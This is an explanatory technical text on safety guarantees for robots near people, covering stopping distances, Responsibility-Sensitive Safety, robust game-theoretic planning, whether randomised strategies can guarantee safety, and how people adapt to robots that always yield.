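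Some filters don't need a precomputed safe set. The designer picks a fallback manoeuvre, such as full braking. Before each command, the filter checks whether the robot could carry it out for one control cycle and then still complete the fallback safely, whatever the person does. If not, the robot starts the fallback that the filter verified one cycle earlier. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such methods: backup control barrier functions, model predictive shielding and gatekeeper. Relying on one manoeuvre makes the check easier, but the filter may reject a command that would have been safe with a different manoeuvre.

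*Physical AI* warns that the filter needs more than correct mathematics. It must finish its calculation before the next command is due, and it needs recent sensor data with justified error bounds. It also needs a fallback action for when its optimiser finds no solution. Without rules for handing control back to the planner, the robot may switch rapidly between driving and braking.

### How much room a robot needs to stop

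Suppose a robot and a person are moving towards each other, the robot at 1 m/s and the person at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². It covers 0.2 metres while reacting and another 0.25 metres during the 0.5 seconds it takes to brake, so it stops after 0.7 seconds and 0.45 metres. In that time the person covers 1.12 metres. To stop before they meet, the robot must therefore start reacting when they are at least 1.57 metres apart.

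For a robot at speed v with reaction time T and braking a, and a person approaching at speed v_h, the required separation is

S = v_h(T + v/a) + vT + v²/(2a) + C,

where C allows for sensing errors and is zero in the example. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) uses a distance with these ingredients from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. The speed of 1.6 m/s is the specification's value for people whose speed the robot does not measure, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021).

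The person's walking accounts for more than 70% of the 1.57 metres, so a robot that stops sooner needs much less room. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives the example of an industrial arm that moves at 5 m/s but stops within about a tenth of a second. The arm needs only 0.236 metres, not counting any allowance for errors in locating the person.

The calculation guarantees that the robot is stationary at the moment of contact, not that contact never happens. In the worst case the person arrives just as the robot stops, and they can also walk into it later. Extra distance doesn't rule out contact, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s will eventually catch a robot whose top speed is 1 m/s. The robot can ensure by itself that it never moves while touching a person, but avoiding contact altogether also depends on the person. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative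 Applications* (2025) explains that the force limits for collaborative robots, by contrast, allow contact with a moving robot.

The same formula gives a speed limit for any distance. At a separation of one metre, the limit is 0.59 m/s. If somebody could step out of a doorway a metre ahead of the robot, it must therefore slow to that speed before it sees anyone.

### Guarantees about fault

If somebody walks into a robot that has already stopped, most people would blame the person. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of rules for driverless cars, defines this kind of blame mathematically. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it, and could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. RSS therefore aims for the weaker guarantee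 that the car never causes an accident, though it may still be in one.

RSS has five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. The first becomes a minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2β_min) − v_f²/(2β_max), or zero if this is negative.

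The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case, the front car brakes at β_max, while the rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at only β_min. With both cars at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², β_min = 4 m/s² and β_max = 8 m/s², the minimum safe distance is about 23 metres.

The proof is by induction over time. No rear-end collision can happen while the distance is at least d. When it falls below d, the rear car must brake, and the formula ensures that it either stops in time or regains a safe distance. The same argument then applies again. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as rules that, if followed, guarantee as a mathematical theorem that no collisions occur. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof for movement along the lane, carried out in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

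If the front car brakes harder than β_max, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide. Setting β_max to infinity would remove this exception, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, the required distance would rise from 23 to 35 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose such limits because the limits determine what drivers may assume about each other.

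The RSS guarantee is deterministic, but it concerns who is responsible for a collision and does not rule out injury. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. Under RSS, the car may assume that she will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If she steps out too late for it to stop and is hit, the car has still followed every rule.

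For two road users moving towards each other, RSS expects both to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example for a pedestrian uses a delay of half a second and braking at 2 m/s². With those values, the person in the stopping example, moving at 1.6 m/s, would need 1.44 metres to stop. Adding the robot's 0.45 metres gives 1.89 metres, leaving out the acceleration that RSS also allows for. This is longer than the 1.57 metres above because it prevents any contact, provided the person also stops. The 1.57 metres doesn't require the person to cooperate, but they could still come into contact with the robot after it has stopped.

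### Considering fewer human actions

A robot that guards against everything a person could physically do is often too cautious to be useful. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a driverless car gives up merging into a roundabout even though the other driver is making room for it. Several planners still model the interaction as a zero-sum game but consider a narrower range of human actions.

Tian and colleagues' planner assumes that a human driver either leads, expecting the robot to adapt, or follows. It estimates which role the driver has taken and how closely the driver's behaviour matches the model. It then discards movements that are very unlikely under the model and recomputes the backward reachable tube for the rest. When the driver's behaviour fits the model badly, the planner discards very little and again allows for almost everything the driver could physically do.

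The widening may come too late. Suppose the robot in the stopping example assumes that a slow walker will stay below 1 m/s, so that a distance of 1.15 metres is enough. When they are 1.2 metres apart, the walker speeds up to 1.6 m/s. The robot immediately returns to the full worst case, but that requires 1.57 metres. Even if it reacts with only its usual 0.2-second delay, it is still moving at about 0.4 m/s when they touch. Hu and colleagues therefore list this method as lacking a *recursive* safety guarantee, one that carries over from each decision to the next. *Safety with Agency* (2025) similarly criticises filters that adapt to a robot's uncertainty about people but have no clear statement of the conditions they cover, and says they often fail more.

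Deception Game, by Hu and colleagues, deals with this by planning for how the robot's beliefs may change. Its state includes everyone's position and the probability the robot assigns to each type of person. In the main example, a car does not know whether somebody crossing the road is a pedestrian, who crosses at up to 2 m/s, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 m/s. If the probability of a type falls below a threshold, the car stops guarding against actions that only this type could take. An opponent could exploit this by acting like a pedestrian for a while and then moving at a Segway's speed. Because the calculation includes such deception, the car keeps enough room to respond if its beliefs change. It can also move in ways that make the person reveal their type.

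Hu and colleagues prove that the robot stays safe and reaches its goal if it starts in the computed safe set and people never take an action that the robot has stopped guarding against. They call the second condition the *inference hypothesis*. They solved a version of the game with five state variables to high accuracy on a grid and ran 1,000 simulated trials, counting a collision or leaving the road as a failure. The times are for people who obey the hypothesis.

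| Car's policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Failures, hypothesis broken | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the most likely type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.49 s |
| Ignore currently unlikely types | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.20 s |
| Guard against every type | 0% | 0% | 6.27 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 3.3% | 4.73 s |

The Deception Game's policy was almost as fast as the policy that acts on its best guess, and it had no failures while the hypothesis held. When people violated the hypothesis, it failed about as often as the policy that ignores unlikely types. Only the policy that guards against every type was safe in both cases.

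The proof does not extend to larger problems, where Hu and colleagues approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. With 18 state variables, the learned Deception Game policy failed in 5.7% of trials against an adversary that respected the hypothesis and in 36.4% against one that did not. The learned policy for guarding against every type failed in 22.3% and 8.1% of trials, respectively. It was meant to handle the worst case, so these failures show that training had not found a true worst-case solution.

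*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) extends the idea to people who respond to the robot's plans. In its simulation, a robot arm and a human arm reach for objects on the same table, and the robot can reach for one object first to lead the person to choose another. Over 1,000 trials, the learned policy collided in 1.9% of trials and took 1.9 seconds on average, while a learned policy that treats the person as a full adversary collided in 1.4% and took 2.6 seconds. Neither policy has been proven safe. In *From Gambits to Assurances*, Hu (2025) says that learned safety filters are hard to assure because they are black boxes, and proposes checking them while the robot runs by computing an overestimate of where their commands could lead.

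### Searching for the worst case

Christie and Losey's method, *Monte Carlo linear-quadratic games*, is meant for robots that must plan in real time. It first simplifies the problem by treating motion as linear and costs as quadratic, because a computer can solve such games quickly. The solution gives a first guess at the robot's plan and the person's worst response. A random search on the original problem then improves both. An inner loop tries small changes to the person's movements and mostly keeps those that raise the robot's cost. An outer loop changes the robot's plan, tests it against the worst response found so far and mostly keeps changes that lower the cost. Both loops sometimes accept changes that work against their aims, to avoid getting stuck. The designer can also set a safety margin, λ, which limits how far the imagined person's movements may depart from a prediction.

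This only approximates a guarantee. The search approaches the robust plan as iterations increase, but a real robot has to stop searching and act. If the inner loop misses the most damaging human response, the plan looks safer than it is. The cost also combines progress on the task with closeness to the person, so even an exact solution would rule out collisions only if a collision cost more than the upper value, which the cost of that solution cannot exceed.

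Christie and Losey ran 100 simulations for each of three tasks. Their method needed the least computing time and, where they could compute the exact solution, came closest to it. The exact solver took more than an hour in the driving task, and they could not run it in a task with two robot arms and 26 state variables. In a further simulation, raising λ led to fewer collisions but longer routes.

In a user study, 24 people built a Lego tower while a small drone circled the room. Each participant spent five minutes with the new method and five with an existing planner that relies on repeated linear-quadratic approximations. The drone came within half a metre of people significantly less often under the new method, though these close approaches, which the study counted as "collisions", still occurred. Participants also rated the new method as safer and more attentive. The drone completed more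 circuits with it, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The study is good evidence that the search improves on the approximation it starts from, but it did not test the method against the most damaging behaviour a person could choose.

### What the guarantees depend on

Hu writes that strict guarantees in human-robot interaction hold only within an *operational design domain*, which specifies where the robot will work and what counts as failure. The guarantees' other assumptions depend on the method.

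| Method | What it proves | Main assumptions | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe set, by deletion or Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | No violation, for ever or for the chosen period | Correct limits on how people and robot move; accurate sensing; a start inside the set; small numerical errors | The filter may intervene too late |
| Control barrier function | The robot stays where b is zero or more | An acceptable command always exists | The filter has no command to apply |
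| Filter with a fallback | The fallback always remains available | The manoeuvre works as predicted and ends somewhere safe | The robot may start a manoeuvre that it cannot finish safely |
| RSS | The robot causes no collision | Others stay within the assumed limits | A collision can happen, with the fault assigned to somebody else |
| Confidence-aware model | Safety against the actions currently considered | The person stays within that range | The robot may already be too close when the range widens |
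| Deception Game, solved on a grid | Safety and arrival at the goal | The inference hypothesis; small numerical errors | 3.3% failures in one simulated test |
| Learned policies and Monte Carlo search | Nothing in finite time | Training or search finds the worst case | The plan is less safe than it seems |

The stopping example shows roughly how bad a failed assumption can be. Suppose the robot keeps its 1.57 metres, but the person runs at 3 m/s instead of walking at 1.6. Or suppose the person walks as expected, but icy pavement limits the robot's braking to 1 m/s². Or suppose the only problem is that the camera first detects the person at one metre. In each case the robot violates its constraint, because it is still moving at about 0.6 m/s when they touch. But braking has removed roughly two-thirds of its original kinetic energy, and with it much of the danger.

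A guarantee that covers one person at a time can also fail when several people are present. A robot that only brakes avoids this problem, because braking for one person never requires it to speed up for another. But a robot that swerves to avoid someone on its left may move towards someone on its right. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS so that the responses it requires to different road users never conflict. Without such a design, the game has to include everyone at once, and solving it exactly soon takes too much computation as the number of people grows.

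Stopping is sometimes unsafe. A robot that stops on a road crossing protects the pedestrian in front of it but remains in the path of traffic. The designer then has to count being stationary in the road as a failure too, and the robot may enter the crossing only if it is certain to get across. Because pedestrians could block its way at any moment, a robot that plans for the full worst case might never start.

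## Can randomising help a robot keep a safety limit?

When no deterministic strategy keeps a robot safe against every person, choosing at random can raise its chance of staying safe. In a game with finitely many states and actions, though, randomising can't raise that chance to one, because if a randomised strategy keeps the safety constraint with probability one against every person, some deterministic strategy does too.

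### The corridor with a coin

In the corridor example, a robot and a person meet head-on and collide if both move to the same side. Suppose they choose left or right at the same moment. If the robot uses a pure strategy, a person who knows its rule can hit it every time. Alternating sides or following a long, complicated pattern doesn't help, because the rule still fixes the next move.

Now let the robot go left with probability p and the person with probability q. They collide with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If p is one half, the collision probability is one half for every q. For any other p, the person can pick the side the robot is more likely to choose and hit it more than half the time. The robot's best strategy is therefore to toss a fair coin, which avoids a collision half the time. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) gives the same value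 for one round of a similar game, in which one player throws a snowball at the left or right window and the other has to stand behind one of them.

Going from certain collision to an even chance is a large improvement in a single encounter, but the risk accumulates over repeated encounters. Over ten such encounters, the chance of avoiding every collision is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

If the robot has a third action, stopping, that never violates the constraint, randomising does not make it safer, and mixing in unsafe actions makes it less safe. For example, a robot that stops in 98% of encounters and chooses between the other two actions by coin toss in the rest can violate the constraint in 1% of encounters, and at least once in nearly 10% of series of ten.

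### Why randomness cannot create a guarantee

De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish between a *sure* result, which holds in every possible outcome, and an *almost-sure* one, which holds with probability one. Someone who keeps tossing a coin will almost surely see heads eventually, but not surely, because an endless run of tails is possible, though it has probability zero.

For a safety constraint, the distinction does not change what a robot can achieve. In a finite game where both sides see the current state and then act simultaneously, a state is *winning* if some strategy, randomised or not, keeps the constraint from there with probability one against every opponent. Every other state is *losing*.

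1. Take a winning state, a strategy that wins from it, and any action that this strategy might draw there, however rarely.
2. Suppose that some human action, combined with this one, could lead to a losing state. If the person takes it, the game has a positive probability of reaching that losing state.
3. From a losing state, whatever strategy the robot follows, some behaviour by the person causes a violation with positive probability. This includes the rest of the strategy the robot is already following.
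4. The overall probability of a violation would then be positive, which contradicts the assumption that the strategy wins. So every action it might draw leads only to winning states, whatever the person does.
5. The robot can therefore stop drawing. In each winning state it picks one of these actions and takes it every time. It never reaches a losing state, and no winning state violates the constraint, so no outcome contains a violation.

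The new strategy is pure and *memoryless*, meaning it depends only on the current state. Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen (2015) report a matching result in *Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*. If every state's best achievable probability of safety is zero or one, the robot has an optimal pure memoryless strategy.

The winning states are also exactly the safe set that the deletion method finds, even though that method assumes the person sees the robot's choice before replying. A hard guarantee needs a single action that works against every reply, so seeing the action in advance doesn't help the person. De Alfaro and colleagues use the same deletion for simultaneous moves and note that it runs in time proportional to the size of the game.

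The proof relies on the game being finite. With infinitely many choices, randomising can sometimes reduce the probability of a collision to zero when no pure strategy can. Suppose the robot and the person each choose a point across the width of the corridor and collide only if they choose exactly the same one. A person who knows the robot's pure rule can choose the same point, but if the robot draws its point uniformly from the whole width, they collide with probability zero. Real robots and people have width, however, so the person can always find a position with a positive chance of contact.

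Randomising can also help when the limit is on average damage. In the example from Castellano and colleagues, each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage. Suppose the limit is half a unit. A pure strategy can only do a whole number of units of damage, so it must do none and earns no reward. A robot that goes left with probability one third each time averages half a unit of damage and half a unit of reward. Randomising helps here only because the limit allows some damage.

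### How close to certainty can the robot get?

In a finite game with observed states, if no pure strategy guarantees safety, the robot's best achievable probability of staying safe is strictly below one. A designer therefore cannot find a series of randomised strategies that are safe with probability 99%, 99.9% and so on, approaching 100% without reaching it. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2008) state in *Termination Criteria for Solving Concurrent Safety and Reachability Games* the known theorem that optimal memoryless strategies exist for safety objectives in these games. If the robot could get as close to 100% as it liked, an optimal strategy would reach 100%, and by the proof above a pure strategy would too.

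The deletion method gives a rough lower bound on the probability of a violation. Suppose that the person picks one of m possible actions with equal probability each time, and that each pair of robot and human actions has only one result. If the method deleted a state in round k, then whatever the robot does there, at least one human action leads to a violation or to a state deleted in an earlier round. The person picks such an action with probability at least 1/m. A violation follows after at most k such picks in a row, so its probability is at least (1/m)ᵏ. In the corridor without a stop action, m is 2 and k is 1, which gives the one half found above.

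Finding the exact highest probability of staying within the safety limit is much harder than finding the safe set. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger, 2012) presents a method that approaches this probability from below. Earlier methods approached it only from above and did not show when to stop. A designer who uses both kinds of method can stop once the two estimates are close enough.

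A robot may also be unable to carry out the best strategy. Chatterjee, Hansen and Ibsen-Jensen describe a game called Purgatory Duel, in which one player hides a number and the other has to guess it several times in a row. A coin toss decides who guesses each time. To play almost optimally, the player with the safety objective must take some actions with extremely small probabilities. The smallest is one in N, where N grows doubly exponentially with the number of states (its exponent itself grows exponentially). No realistic amount of testing could show that a robot takes such an action at the right rate.

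Randomising sometimes gives a chance of safety but no minimum chance that a designer could quote. In another game from de Alfaro and colleagues, a runner hiding behind a hill tries to get home, and a guard with one snowball tries to stop them. If the runner sets off with probability 1% in each round, the guard succeeds at most 1% of the time, and the runner can make this figure as small as they like. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010) nevertheless describes a single randomised strategy that gives the guard some chance of success against every runner.

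### If the person sees the robot's choice

In a *turn-based* game, only one player chooses at a time, and the other sees the choice before acting. Tossing a coin doesn't help a robot that has to choose its side of the corridor first, because the person sees the result before moving. A robot that chooses second can respond to the person's choice, so it doesn't need to randomise.

The same is true of turn-based games in general. On the robot's turn, each action has a best achievable probability of staying safe from then on. Choosing among the actions at random gives an average of these probabilities, which cannot exceed the highest. Both sides therefore have optimal strategies that are pure and memoryless, even if chance affects what happens after each action. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* adds that randomising may still help to construct equilibria when the players are not simply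 opponents.

Real encounters fall between the two cases. A person can see a robot begin to turn and respond a moment later, so a random choice protects the robot only until the person has had time to see it and react. A slow delivery robot that starts turning several metres away gives the person plenty of time. The even chance in the corridor is then too optimistic for a robot that cannot stop or change its choice.

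### If the robot cannot see the person's choice

Suppose the person has already chosen a side, but a parked trolley blocks the robot's view. The moves are no longer simultaneous, but the robot still doesn't know which side the person chose, so its best chance without a stop action is still a coin toss. In *Randomness for Free*, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that turn-based games with hidden information can reproduce simultaneous moves in general.

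They also show that randomising gives no advantage in turn-based games where both sides see everything, or when a single decision-maker with incomplete information faces only chance. In the other kinds of game, randomised strategies can do better. A robot with a poor camera therefore gains nothing from randomising if its designer models people as a random process with known probabilities and wants only to maximise the chance of staying safe. It may gain something if the designer models people as opponents.

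Even when some information is hidden, if a randomised strategy can guarantee safety, a deterministic one can too. Suppose a randomised strategy is safe with probability one, and the designer replaces each draw with one fixed action that the robot might have drawn after the same observations. Any violation happens after a finite number of steps, so if the new strategy could lead to one, the old strategy could have produced the same sequence of actions and events with positive probability. This would contradict the assumption that the old strategy was safe with probability one, so the new deterministic strategy is safe in every outcome.

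The pure strategy may now need memory, because the robot can use earlier observations to work out where the person might be. In *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect Information*, Gripon and Serre (2009) have the player track its *knowledge*, the set of states it cannot rule out. After each action, the player works out which states could follow from a state in this set and removes those that do not fit the new observation.

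To give a hard guarantee, the robot needs an action that is safe in every state it cannot rule out. Behind the trolley, the person could be on the left or on the right. Each state has a safe action, but no sideways move is safe in both, so the robot has to stop.

Keeping track of these sets can take a lot of computation. A game with 20 states has about a million possible sets, and each further state doubles the number. Giving up randomness can also require more memory when the aim is to reach a goal. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (2011) shows that a player using a pure strategy may have to remember more than its current knowledge in cases where a player using a randomised strategy would not.

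### Getting past somebody

Randomising is more useful when the robot has to reach a goal. Suppose a pillar divides a corridor into two passages, and a child is trying to block a robot. The robot and the child choose a passage at the same moment. If they choose different ones, the robot gets past before the child can change sides. Otherwise, the robot stops well short of the child, backs out and tries again.

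A child who knows the robot's rule can block a pure strategy forever. If the robot tosses a coin, it has a one in two chance of getting past on each attempt, whatever the child does. The chance that it is still stuck after ten attempts is 1 in 1,024, the same figure as in the collision example, but here it favours the robot. The robot eventually gets through with probability one, after two attempts on average, but success is not guaranteed by any fixed deadline.

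Randomising can make success almost sure when no pure strategy can, but it cannot do the same for safety. A robot that randomises fails to get past a person only if every attempt in an endless series is blocked, which has probability zero, whereas a collision needs only one bad draw. De Alfaro and colleagues' snowball game illustrates both results. If the game continues until the snowball hits, a thrower who tosses a coin eventually hits the other player with probability one, and the other player cannot prevent this by randomising.

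Throughout the pillar example, the robot keeps its safety constraint because it can always stop in time. It never threatens to keep moving if the child stays in the way, and it randomises only among safe actions, which trained robots can also learn to do.

### Learning to be unpredictable in a game of tag

Real robots choose among infinitely many whole paths through space. *Learning Mixed Strategies in Trajectory Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to find good mixed strategies over such paths and tests it on a simulated game of tag.

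In a small example of the problem, a pursuer and an evader each choose a point between −1 and 1. The pursuer tries to minimise the squared distance between them, and the evader tries to maximise it. No pure equilibrium exists, because the pursuer's best response is always to match the evader's position, and the evader then does better by moving away. In a mixed equilibrium, the evader chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability and the pursuer stays at 0, which gives a squared distance of 1. If the pursuer moves to x instead, the average squared distance rises to 1 + x².

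In the full game, two players move around a pentagon with limits on speed and acceleration. To find a mixed strategy, the method repeats these steps:

1. A neural network for each player looks at both starting positions and proposes several reference movements.
2. An optimiser turns each proposal into a path that respects the walls and the player's physical limits.
3. The program calculates a score for every pairing of a pursuer's path with an evader's path, which gives a table like the one for the crossing.
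4. It solves this table for equilibrium probabilities, one for each path.
5. During training, it adjusts both networks so that each player's paths do better against the other's.

During play, each player draws one of its paths using these probabilities. Training took less than three minutes on a laptop, and the trained system then computed a strategy in 2 milliseconds on average. Choosing the paths well mattered more than having many. A pursuer with two learned paths did better than one with 20 paths sampled at random.

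Peters and colleagues then let players with mixed strategies compete against players restricted to pure ones. The score is essentially the average distance between the players, adjusted for effort, so the evader wants it to be high. In one test, the players planned once for 20 time steps, from 100 starting states. In the other, they updated their plans every nine steps, for 500 updates from each of five starting states.

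| Evader | Pursuer | Score, planning once | Score, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Pure | 1.370 | 0.903 |
| Mixed | Pure | 1.672 | 1.463 |
| Pure | Mixed | 1.502 | 1.289 |
| Mixed | Mixed | 1.577 | 1.360 |

The evader did better with a mixed strategy, whether the pursuer's strategy was pure or mixed. With replanning, randomising raised the evader's score by 62% against a pure pursuer, but by less than 6% against a mixed one. The pursuer benefited from randomising only when the evader also randomised. Against a pure evader, the pursuer did better by predicting the evader's path and committing to an interception.

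Scores were generally lower with replanning, which Peters and colleagues attribute to the pursuer's ability to react to the evader's choice before the distance becomes large. This fits the turn-based result, since a random choice helps less once the opponent can see it and respond. Players with pure strategies were not perfectly predictable when they planned once, because their solver started from random guesses and could settle on different paths. This seems to have helped the pure evader.

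The experiment shows that randomising helps a robot avoid prediction, but it does not test a safety constraint. The method guarantees that each path respects the player's own limits, such as walls and top speed, whenever possible. It handles anything that depends on both players, including avoiding a collision, only through the score, so an evader with a high average distance may still touch the pursuer on some runs.

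### Mixed strategies as a model of other people

A robot can also use mixed strategies to predict people without acting randomly itself. *Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2025) infers such strategies from recorded movements. The method first learns how each individual tends to move towards a goal, ignoring everyone else. It then learns a cost for conflicts between paths, such as when two paths come too close together.

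To predict an encounter, the program generates 200 possible paths for each individual and gives them equal weights. It then repeatedly lowers the weight of paths that conflict with the others' likely paths. The result is an equilibrium in which everyone balances avoiding conflicts against moving as they usually would.

Sun and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where a robot and four other agents started on a circle with a radius of four metres and had to reach the opposite side. They trained it on 50 recorded trials, which took under 20 minutes. A collision here means coming closer to another agent than the four simulated agents came to each other.

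| What the robot used | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| The other agents' true costs | 0% |
| The correct type of game, with costs estimated from data | 2% |
| Inferred mixed strategies | 1% |
| Inferred mixed strategies, with noisy position measurements | 2% |
| Individual habits only, with no game | 8% |
| No attempt to avoid others | 17% |

Modelling the interaction cut collisions from 8% to 1%. The method took 0.08 seconds per time step, compared with 0.20 for solving the original game. But it places no hard limit on collisions, and it was tested only with simulated agents, not real people. Each agent followed a pure strategy, with preferences that varied from trial to trial, so the mixed strategies describe the robot's uncertainty about the agents, not randomising by them.

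The robot follows the mean of its own inferred mixed strategy instead of drawing a path from it. This makes its movement more predictable, but the mean may be a poor choice when the good paths lie on different sides of a person. If passing on the left and on the right are equally likely, their average leads straight towards the person.

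## What happens when people learn that a robot always yields?

If people learn that a robot always yields, some stop yielding to it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this can make a cautious robot more dangerous in the long run than one that sometimes pushes ahead. Whether they are right depends on what causes the crashes and how many people take advantage of the robot.

### Rewards people notice and risks they don't

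In the model, a very large population of people meets a very large population of identical robots. Before each encounter, the person and the robot each choose to yield or to go, and neither can change that choice during the encounter. Each combination of choices gives both a reward and carries a probability of a crash. People respond only to the rewards, whereas the robots also have information about the crash risks because they can pool their data.

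Zhang and colleagues assume that going brings a higher reward than yielding if the other side yields, and a lower one if the other side goes. The daily crossing in the first section satisfies both assumptions.

The numbers come from a simulated meeting between a human driver and a driverless car on a narrow paved road with gravel beside it. If both yield, they slow down and pass each other on the paved part. If only one yields, it has to crawl along the gravel while the other drives down the middle at full speed. If both go, they squeeze past each other at full speed. Random disturbances push the cars off their intended paths, and a car that is on the gravel and moving faster than a crawl may crash. The reward is the distance a car covers, minus a charge for fuel. One version of the simulation, called Type A, gives these values:

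| Robot | Person | Robot's reward | Person's reward | Crashes per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields | Yields | 65.5 | 65.5 | 0.78 |
| Yields | Goes | 17.9 | 96.8 | 1.09 |
| Goes | Yields | 96.8 | 17.9 | 1.09 |
| Goes | Goes | −69.2 | −69.2 | 1.47 |

Total reward is highest and crashes are fewest when both the person and the robot yield. But a person who expects the robot to yield can raise their own reward from 65.5 to 96.8 by going.

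### Why everybody ends up going

Let x be the share of encounters in which people yield, and y the share in which robots yield. Write R_YG for the reward to somebody who yields while the other side goes, and likewise for the other combinations. On average, a person who yields instead of going gains

A = R_YG − R_GG + y(R_YY + R_GG − R_YG − R_GY).

In Type A, this is about 87.2 − 118.5y. If the robot never yields, a person gains 87 by yielding, and if it always yields, a person loses 31. The two choices pay the same when y equals

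L = (R_GG − R_YG) / (R_YY + R_GG − R_GY − R_YG),

which is about 0.74. L is also the rate at which both sides yield in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

Zhang and colleagues use three learning rules from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population:

- Under *replicator dynamics*, people copy others who are doing better, and x changes at the rate A·x(1 − x).
- Under *Smith dynamics*, people compare the two choices directly. The rate is A(1 − x) if yielding pays more, and A·x if going pays more.
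- Under *Brown–Nash–von Neumann dynamics*, people compare each choice with the average reward, and the rates are A(1 − x)² and A·x².

All the rules move people towards whichever choice currently has the higher payoff, though at different speeds. If the robot always yields, A equals R_YY − R_GY, which is negative by assumption. The share of people who yield therefore keeps falling towards zero, provided that some people yield and some go at the start. The paper proves this for any mixture of the three rules.

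If 90% of people yield at first, Type A with an always-yielding robot begins with 0.81 crashes per 1,000 encounters and a total reward of 129. In the long run, crashes rise to 1.09 per 1,000 and the total reward falls to 115.

### A robot that pushes back

The paper's alternative is a controller that adjusts how often the robot yields based on what people do. The designer first sets a limit on the expected crash risk. The controller then looks at the pairs of human and robot yielding rates at which people have no reason to change, and selects the pair with the highest total reward within this limit. In Type A, with a limit of 0.9 crashes per 1,000 encounters, people always yield and the robot yields 74% of the time.

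At exactly that rate, people do equally well by yielding or going, so nothing would bring them back if they began to drift. The controller therefore sets

y = L − k(x* − x),

where x* is the target for people and k is a positive constant. If fewer people yield than the target, the robot yields less often than L, which makes yielding pay. With k = 1 and 90% of people yielding, the robot yields in 64% of encounters. As more people yield, it returns to 74%. Zhang and colleagues prove that both sides reach the target if people follow the learning rules.

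The limit on risk applies only once the share of people who yield has settled. In the run that starts with 90% of people yielding, the paper's figures imply about 0.93 crashes per 1,000 encounters at first, slightly above the limit. The formula also gives a negative probability if fewer than about 26% of people yield, so a designer would have to set a minimum of zero. In the published version, Zhang and colleagues say that short-term effects, which they have not yet assessed, may matter for safety. They also did not test the controller with detailed vehicle motion.

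### The result depends on the kind of encounter

Zhang and colleagues divide encounters into four types, based on whether one or both sides should yield to get the highest total reward and the lowest crash risk. It is best for both to yield on both measures in Type A, on reward only in Type B, on crash risk only in Type C, and on neither in Type D. The next table gives long-run results calculated from the paper's rewards and risks. Each cell shows crashes per 1,000 encounters, then the total reward to both sides.

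| Type, with the paper's example | Robot always yields | Mixed equilibrium | Controller at its safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: junction with stop signs | 1.09; 115 | 0.95; 106 | 0.86; 127 |
| B: narrow road with falling rocks | 1.34; 69 | 1.46; 101 | 1.34; 69 |
| C: changing lanes | 0.730; 136 | 1.48; 82 | 0.728; 136 |
| D: changing lanes at high speed | 0.44; 138 | 0.67; 102 | 0.44; 138 |

In Type A, the controller has 21% fewer crashes and a higher total reward than the always-yielding robot. In Types B and D, no policy in the model is safer in the long run than always yielding. When people exploit the robot, one side yields and the other goes, which is the safest combination in those types. On the road with falling rocks, for example, two polite drivers spend longer in danger while they work out who should pass first.

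Always yielding does sacrifice a lot of reward in Type B. If the designer accepts 1.46 crashes per 1,000 encounters instead of 1.34, the controller can raise the total reward from 69 to 105. With a limit of 1.4 crashes per 1,000, which the paper uses in its simulations, the highest total reward is about 86, and the robot goes in 54% of encounters.

In Type C, the controller can reduce crashes by only about 0.3%. To do that, the robot would have to go instead of yielding in nearly 99% of encounters, because people of this type yield only if it almost never does. The safety argument against always yielding therefore depends almost entirely on Type A.

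### Where the crashes come from

The paper calls its always-yielding robot "deterministic worst-case safe control", but the robot still has crashes when everybody yields. The disturbances are drawn from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so a car can always end up on the gravel at speed, and no controller in the simulation could offer a deterministic safety guarantee.

The robot's safety rule also doesn't cover the crashes. The yielding robot keeps a safe distance from the other car, but the model counts a crash by either car on the gravel. If a human driver speeds down the middle of the road and slides off, that crash counts against the robot's policy even if the robot kept its distance.

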